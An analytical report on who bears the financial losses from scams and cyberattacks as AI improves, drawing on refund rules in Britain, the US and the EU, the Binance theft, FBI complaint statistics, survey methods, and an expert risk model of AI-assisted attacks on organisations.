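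The agreed text, published by the European Parliament (2026), also requires banks to wait four hours by default before applying a higher spending limit that a customer has set remotely. This delay would help against fake emergency calls.

### Losing 5,000 to a cloned voice

Suppose a caller uses a clone of Ruth's daughter's voice to get $5,000 out of Ruth's account if she lives in the United States, or £5,000 if she lives in Britain. She discovers the fraud and reports it the same day. The table shows how much of the money she could lose under the rules.

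| How the money leaves her account | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sends it to an account in her own country | $5,000 | £0 to £100 |
| Ruth reads out a security code and the caller makes the transfer | up to $50 | up to £35, or £5,000 if she was grossly negligent |
| Ruth sends it to an account abroad | $5,000 | £5,000 |
| Ruth sends it to a cryptocurrency exchange | $5,000 | £5,000 |

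In the first case, if Ruth lives in the UK, she gets back at least £4,900, with her bank and the thief's bank each paying half. Her bank could refuse if it showed that she had been very careless, but firms have rejected only 3% of claims for that reason. If she lives in the US, she has no right to a refund from either bank. In the EU, she would also lose the full amount, even under the new regulation, because the caller posed as her daughter and not as her bank.

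Banks would therefore bear the losses from better exploits in all these places. Losses from more convincing lies would fall on individuals in the United States and mostly on banks in Britain.

### How refunds change behaviour

A bank that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The British rule also gives a reason to the bank that holds the thief's account, which seldom had to pay anything before. One firm told Frontier Economics that without the rule it "wouldn't have been introducing major change on the mule side", meaning accounts used to receive and move stolen money.

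In the rule's first year, the value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This pattern is consistent with the rule working, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and there was no group of exempt firms to compare them with.

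The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), objects that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts scams when a firm closes the claim, so its figure includes many that began before the rule. Frontier Economics counts them when the payment happened, so it misses scams that victims haven't noticed yet. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light. So it is too early to say how the rule has affected long scams such as romance baiting, which cheap AI conversation might make more common.

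Some scammers have probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. Frontier Economics estimated the rule's net benefit, after firms' extra costs, at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in scam payments abroad, and scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

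There is little sign that refunds make customers careless, which is the usual objection to them. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports "no evidence" of reckless behaviour. Claims that firms rejected because the customer had invented the scam made up only 0.5% of all claims by value. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey of more than 1,500 British adults in which victims who had got their money back felt more vigilant.

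This evidence is not a very strong test of whether refunds make people careless. Firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove, so they may be refunding careless customers too. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn about it. But the most common scams involve purchases of under £200, and someone who loses £150 may get only £50 back, so people still have a good reason to be careful.

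Bank refunds give the companies that carry scammers' messages little added incentive to stop scams. UK Finance complains that only banks reimburse victims, although most scams start online or by phone. The EU reform will in some cases make online platforms repay banks that have refunded scam victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

### Who paid for the Binance theft

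Stolen cryptocurrency is different because no bank can reverse the transfer. The largest theft so far began with an employee's compromised laptop at Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers took $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance froze withdrawals and promised to reimburse everyone. By 1 November, it had replaced about 95% of the stolen coins from its own treasury and its emergency and insurance funds, according to The Straits Times (*Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft*, 2026). Two days later, Altus put the figure at 98% (*Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*, 2026).

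Brooks (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, that Binance had since reimbursed its users. But withdrawals began to reopen only on 1 November, when bitcoin was about 5% below its price before the theft. Any customer who urgently needed money before then couldn't withdraw it, and a refund of the coins doesn't make up for that.

Customers got their money back because Binance could afford to repay them. The hackers took about 3.7% of the $171 billion in assets it held the day before the theft. If Binance had divided the loss among its customers, someone with $1,000 there would have lost about $37. Customers of smaller exchanges have done much worse. After a theft in 2016, Bitfinex cut every customer's balance by 36% and gave them tokens, which it later bought back. Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014, and its customers waited about ten years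 for their main repayments to begin.

The law protects cryptocurrency owners unevenly. EU rules make a company that holds customers' coins liable for losses attributable to it, up to the coins' market value, but this helps only if the company can pay. In the United States, the CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some cryptocurrency accounts, then withdrew the proposal in May. People who keep coins in their own wallets cannot seek compensation from an exchange. In 2026, hackers took more than $100 million in bitcoin from wallets secured with Coinkite devices.

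Binance's emergency fund now holds about $500 million, half its usual size, and the company has to replenish it. Binance originally built the fund from a share of its trading fees, so customers had paid in advance for part of their own protection.

### Costs that reach everyone else

It is plausible that the public ends up paying for attacks on companies, but there is little direct evidence of how much of the cost companies pass on. In a 2025 survey by IBM, nearly half of the organisations that had suffered a data breach said they planned to raise prices because of it. Those plans don't prove that customers paid more, and some of the companies may have wanted to raise prices anyway.

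The British refund rule costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for preventing scams and handling claims, or about £1 per adult in the country if they passed all of it on. Frontier Economics found that most firms could absorb the cost for now but couldn't predict the longer-term effects. The rule hasn't increased the total amount firms pay in refunds, because they now refund a larger share of a smaller loss.

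Insurance spreads the cost of attacks to organisations that weren't attacked. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office cited a survey in which more than half of insurance brokers said their clients' cyber insurance prices had risen 10% to 30% in late 2020. A clinic facing such an increase has to find the money in its budget.

The clearest evidence that ordinary people can suffer the worst harm from an attack on an institution comes from interrupted services. In June 2024, before AI models could carry out such attacks, a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. One of the trusts later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the causes.

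### What a refund doesn't repair

Even a full refund can come too late. British firms closed 98% of claims within 35 business days, so roughly 9,000 people or small organisations waited more than seven weeks for a decision. An American bank can generally take ten business days to investigate before it has to credit the money provisionally, which may be too long for someone whose rent is due. Many people would struggle to replace even a small part of Ruth's $5,000. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey, only 63% of US adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

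Frontier Economics cites a British survey in which only half of APP scam victims sought a refund. It also cites a finding that 85% of victims suffer long-term effects, which can include shame, distress and self-doubt. A refund doesn't remove these effects. Romance scam victims also lose somebody they trusted. According to UK Finance, they make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening.

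Stolen records are even harder to compensate for. Equifax's 2019 settlement set aside $31 million for people who wanted cash instead of free credit monitoring, or about 21 cents for each person whose records the hackers took. People who could prove that the breach had cost them money could claim up to $20,000, but it is hard to prove which of many leaks a thief used.

People whose therapy notes are stolen may have no financial loss to claim. Vastaamo, the Finnish psychotherapy company whose patients a hacker blackmailed, went bankrupt in 2021. Its patients could no longer expect much compensation from the company, and nobody could take back the notes the hacker had published.

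## What loss figures, surveys and risk models show

Many of Vastaamo's patients lost no money, so a count of financial losses would leave them out. But most of the available data for comparing the danger to people with the danger to institutions are counts of this kind.

Nobody seems to keep a full record of crimes against private people that shows how the attacker got in, whether he used AI, how much money the victim had and how much they lost. Published figures can still test parts of two predictions. If obstacles such as monetization are what protect Ruth, crimes that start with a hacked phone should stay rare as models improve, and most of the growth should be in attacks on organisations. If the effort required to attack her is what protected her, the number of private victims should rise and the average loss should fall, because attacks that take less effort make it worthwhile to rob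 people with less money.

### What Americans reported to the FBI

The most detailed national figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints and recorded losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI doesn't separate people from organisations, but its crime types allow a rough division:

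| Crime type | Mostly hits | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | People | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Fake technical support | People | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | People | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Impersonation of officials | People | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Business email compromise | Organisations | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion |
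| Data breaches at organisations | Organisations | $0.53 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Ransomware | Organisations | $0.06 billion | $0.03 billion |

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account and redirects a payment. Some victims are individuals, such as a group of home buyers who wired $449,000 to a thief posing as their lawyers, though the FBI acted in time to get the money frozen.

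Losses from the four scams on people nearly doubled in two years, from $6.5 billion to $12.5 billion, while losses from the three crimes against organisations stayed at about $3.5 billion. Break-ins (data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets and SIM swaps) cost $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. Losses from SIM swaps, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to his own phone, fell by almost two thirds, from $48.8 million to $17.4 million. The true share of break-ins is probably higher, because a separate $1.3 billion category for personal data breaches may include many hacked accounts.

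For organisations, these figures are much too low. The average ransomware complaint reported a loss of about $9,000, but Raz and colleagues cite an average ransom of over $2 million. The FBI says its ransomware total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and recovery costs, and excludes cases reported directly to its field offices. It also says some organisations report no loss at all. An attack that cancelled thousands of hospital appointments could therefore add nothing to the total.

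The report is therefore strong evidence that private Americans lose far more money to deception than to exploits, but weak evidence that organisations lose less than individuals.

It also gives a partial test of whether criminals are moving on to people with less money. Complaints about investment scams rose by 52% in 2025 while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500, as the pessimists would predict. But for fake technical support, romance scams and impersonation of officials, the average loss rose slightly even as the number of victims grew. Extortion should be the easiest crime to expand with a model that can read stolen files, but complaints rose by only 3% and losses fell by 14%.

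The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures. More than half of the reports that gave an age came from people under 30, whose losses averaged about $260 per report. Evidently, criminals already thought it worth blackmailing people who could pay only a little before the strongest models arrived. The figures end in 2025, so they can't show what Mythos-class models have changed.

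### Losses by age

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

AARP (2026), the American association for older people, stresses that people aged 60 and over lost more than any other age group, and about 60% more than in 2024. They made about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is roughly their share of the US population, so they don't seem to report crime more often than younger people, though shame may keep some from reporting it. They lose more each time, probably because they have more savings.

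This pattern fits Herley's argument that crime pays best where wealth is concentrated. That is somewhat reassuring for Ruth, who has a modest account, but less so for her retired parents, who may be just as ordinary but have their life savings in one place.

### What counts as AI-related

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million. Widely publicized calls from a supposed relative in distress, which may use a cloned voice, accounted for just over $5 million.

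The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This can miss many cases, because victims may not suspect that a model wrote the scammer's messages. The FBI itself thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. For this reason, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor".

That would be true only if AI had caused all the losses labeled AI-related. A scammer who sells shares in a fake "AI trading robot" may not have used AI, but his victim's complaint will mention it. When a scammer did use AI, the whole loss counts, even if he would have succeeded without it. The true figure could therefore be lower than $893 million, but it is more likely to be higher because victims don't always know that AI was used.

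Even if every labelled loss depended on AI and was new in 2025, these losses would account for only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase. The rest could come from unnoticed use of AI, more people reporting crimes, or gangs simply recruiting more workers. The label can't separate these causes, so it offers little support to either view.

### Britain's figures and the effect of refunds

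Britain's banks and payment firms received 438,300 claims in 18 months from customers who said a scammer had tricked them into sending money. That is about one claim a year for every 240 people, compared with one complaint to the FBI for every 340 Americans, even though the FBI accepts complaints about every kind of internet crime. British victims are probably more likely to report a scam because a claim gives them a good chance of a refund, while an American who files a complaint with the FBI usually gets nothing.

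UK Finance's figures show this kind of fraud rising, while Frontier Economics' figures show it falling, because the two cover different periods and date the scams differently. Neither measures the effect of AI.

### How one answer can add billions

Surveys can reach victims who never complain to anyone. But Florêncio and Herley argued in 2011 that surveys are a very poor way to estimate total losses, because a few extreme answers can dominate the average.

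When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses for a population of 200 million, each answer is multiplied by 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. That person may have misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero. In an election poll, wrong yes and no answers partly cancel out, but errors in reported losses don't, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft, two answers would have added $37 billion to the estimate.

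Surveys are even less reliable for rare crimes. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 loses their savings to a phone exploit each year. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of finding no victims, which would put the rate at zero. If it finds one, its estimate will be ten times too high. And if just 1% of respondents wrongly blame a hacker for some other loss, the survey will count about 100 false victims for every real one. A survey can't show whether frontier AI has doubled a risk this small.

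Large claims can distort the details of the FBI's loss figures, even though the FBI doesn't extrapolate from its complaints and its analysts adjust the losses. Reported malware losses rose fourteenfold in 2025, from $1.4 million to $19.4 million. More than half of the 2025 total came from 93 complaints by people in their fifties, so a few big losses may account for most of an increase that might otherwise look like an effect of AI. The FBI's report also lists $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon but only $193 million in losses of all kinds there, perhaps because the analysts removed one enormous claim from one table and not from the other.

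### Meeting a scam and losing money to one

Yes-or-no questions are more reliable than questions about how much people lost, because each person counts once however much they say they lost. But the results depend on the wording. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found in 2026 that nine in ten Americans had encountered a scam, while in Pew's survey about one adult in five had ever lost money to a scam or attack.

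Surveys of scam exposure count someone who deletes a fake parcel-delivery text as having encountered a scam. If AI doubled the number of these texts and nobody fell for them, people would be more annoyed but no poorer. Once nine in ten people have encountered a scam, that share can hardly rise further, even if losses double. Such a high share is good evidence that criminals can reach nearly everybody cheaply, which was already true of spam. It doesn't show that automation has made ordinary people worth more effort to criminals.

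Pew's figures also suggest that many victims never report to the FBI. If 32% of American adults experienced a scam or attack in a year, that is roughly 85 million people, while the FBI received about a million complaints. Most people who didn't complain probably had little to report, but if even a small share of them had serious losses, that group would outnumber the people who did.

### Did attacks fall in late 2026?

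Newer information on attacks is sketchier and mostly concerns organisations. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a far higher figure than the FBI's for 2025, when only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints, or 0.4%, mentioned AI. Criminals have surely used AI more since then, but a clinic that finds its files locked usually can't tell whether the attackers used AI. "Linked to AI" could also mean anything from a translated ransom note to an attack that a model carried out alone. The 84% figure doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI.

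Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said in September that hacking was increasing in "complexity, sophistication and tempo" (Matishak, 2026, *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper*). By 4 December, he thought attacks seemed to have dipped after a crackdown on a group that had breached the FBI earlier in the year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI cyber chief urges firms to prep for quantum-resistant encryption*).

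The group is almost certainly ShinyHunters, which defaced the FBI's jobs website and stole data on nearly all of the bureau's employees. Authorities in Jordan arrested an alleged key member on 28 September, and the FBI announced another arrest on 9 October (Greig, 2026, *FBI touts another ShinyHunters arrest in response to data breach*).

The apparent dip in attacks is too uncertain to give the calm view much support. If a handful of arrests did reduce attacks across the country, skilled and well-connected people must still be in short supply, despite AI. But "seem to have dipped" is an impression formed over about two months, and other gangs may have been lying low. Three days before DiMolfetta's article, Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, described a new FBI campaign to help organisations whose security teams were overwhelmed.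 In Britain, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks the week before. The dip and the surge could both be real, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total falls.

### A model of the risk to organisations

Past losses can't show what a new model will do, so some researchers ask experts instead. The most detailed attempt comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They describe nine kinds of attack and estimate each one's yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

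expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker's chance of success is the product of his chances at each step, such as getting in, running his program and reaching the valuable files. The experts estimate each chance on the assumption that the previous step has worked.

Small changes multiply quickly. Suppose 10 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, it becomes $10.1 million, about five times as much. Murray and colleagues call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift":

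volume uplift = (attackers × attempts with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts without AI)

In this example it is (15 × 75) ÷ (10 × 50), or 2.25. "Efficacy uplift" is the factor by which the chance of success increases, here 1.5.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, mostly from records of past attacks. They then linked AI's ability to two sets of tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities). Nine security experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies. For example, they supposed that a model could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty, then gave their best guess for a factor, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, they answered again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which gave a spread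 of possible losses.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as how many more criminals would attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. One expert gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, perhaps because he had overlooked the starting value. At least three quarters of the simulated results fell below the average damage, because a few terrible outcomes greatly raised the average, as a few huge claims can in a survey.

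Asking experts about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

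AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every test increased it considerably more. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either beginners or experts more. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

In all nine scenarios, the targets are companies, infrastructure or government bodies, including banks and hospitals, rather than private people. Two pairs of scenarios compare small and large targets, one for ransomware against companies and the other for sabotage of infrastructure sites. These comparisons cover whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger, better-defended victims, but not whether attackers will also move down to smaller ones, which is the dispute about Ruth.

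To apply the same formula to people like her, someone would have to estimate how many criminals attack individuals, how often they succeed and what they gain. The two tests would be a poor guide because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, neither measures skill at deceiving people. Their work therefore moderately supports the view that AI raises the risk to organisations, but it provides almost no evidence either way about private individuals.

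Murray and colleagues' measure of the best available AI is also out of date. It dates from October 2025, when they ran their final simulations, and is based on a model that solved 55% of Cybench and one that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Since then, Mythos Preview has written exploits for major operating systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a hardened company network for $168. Their scenario in which AI solves every test is probably now the better guide to what the strongest models can do. But the simulations also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, which they do for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro but not for the strongest closed ones.

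### Whom experts consider most vulnerable

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI specialists about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The specialists judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for reducing the risks.

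This judgement only weakly supports the pessimistic view because it covers all 24 risks together, including false information, unemployment and environmental harm. People can be the most exposed to these risks overall without being the main victims of hacking. The closest category, "weapons and cyberattacks", combines malware with biological and autonomous weapons, so even its own rating would be poor evidence of the risk to phones and bank accounts.

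The experts gave that category more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Anthropic roughly estimated, a 20% increase made up of fairly ordinary scams and ransoms would add $100 billion in one year. Some experts may have imagined a ruined power grid and others a biological attack, and the combined percentage doesn't separate these scenarios.

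Saeri and colleagues also asked experts which parts of the economy were most vulnerable, and for most of the risks the experts chose information, finance and national security. The researchers did not ask them to choose between people and institutions, and Ruth could be among the most vulnerable partly because her bank is too.
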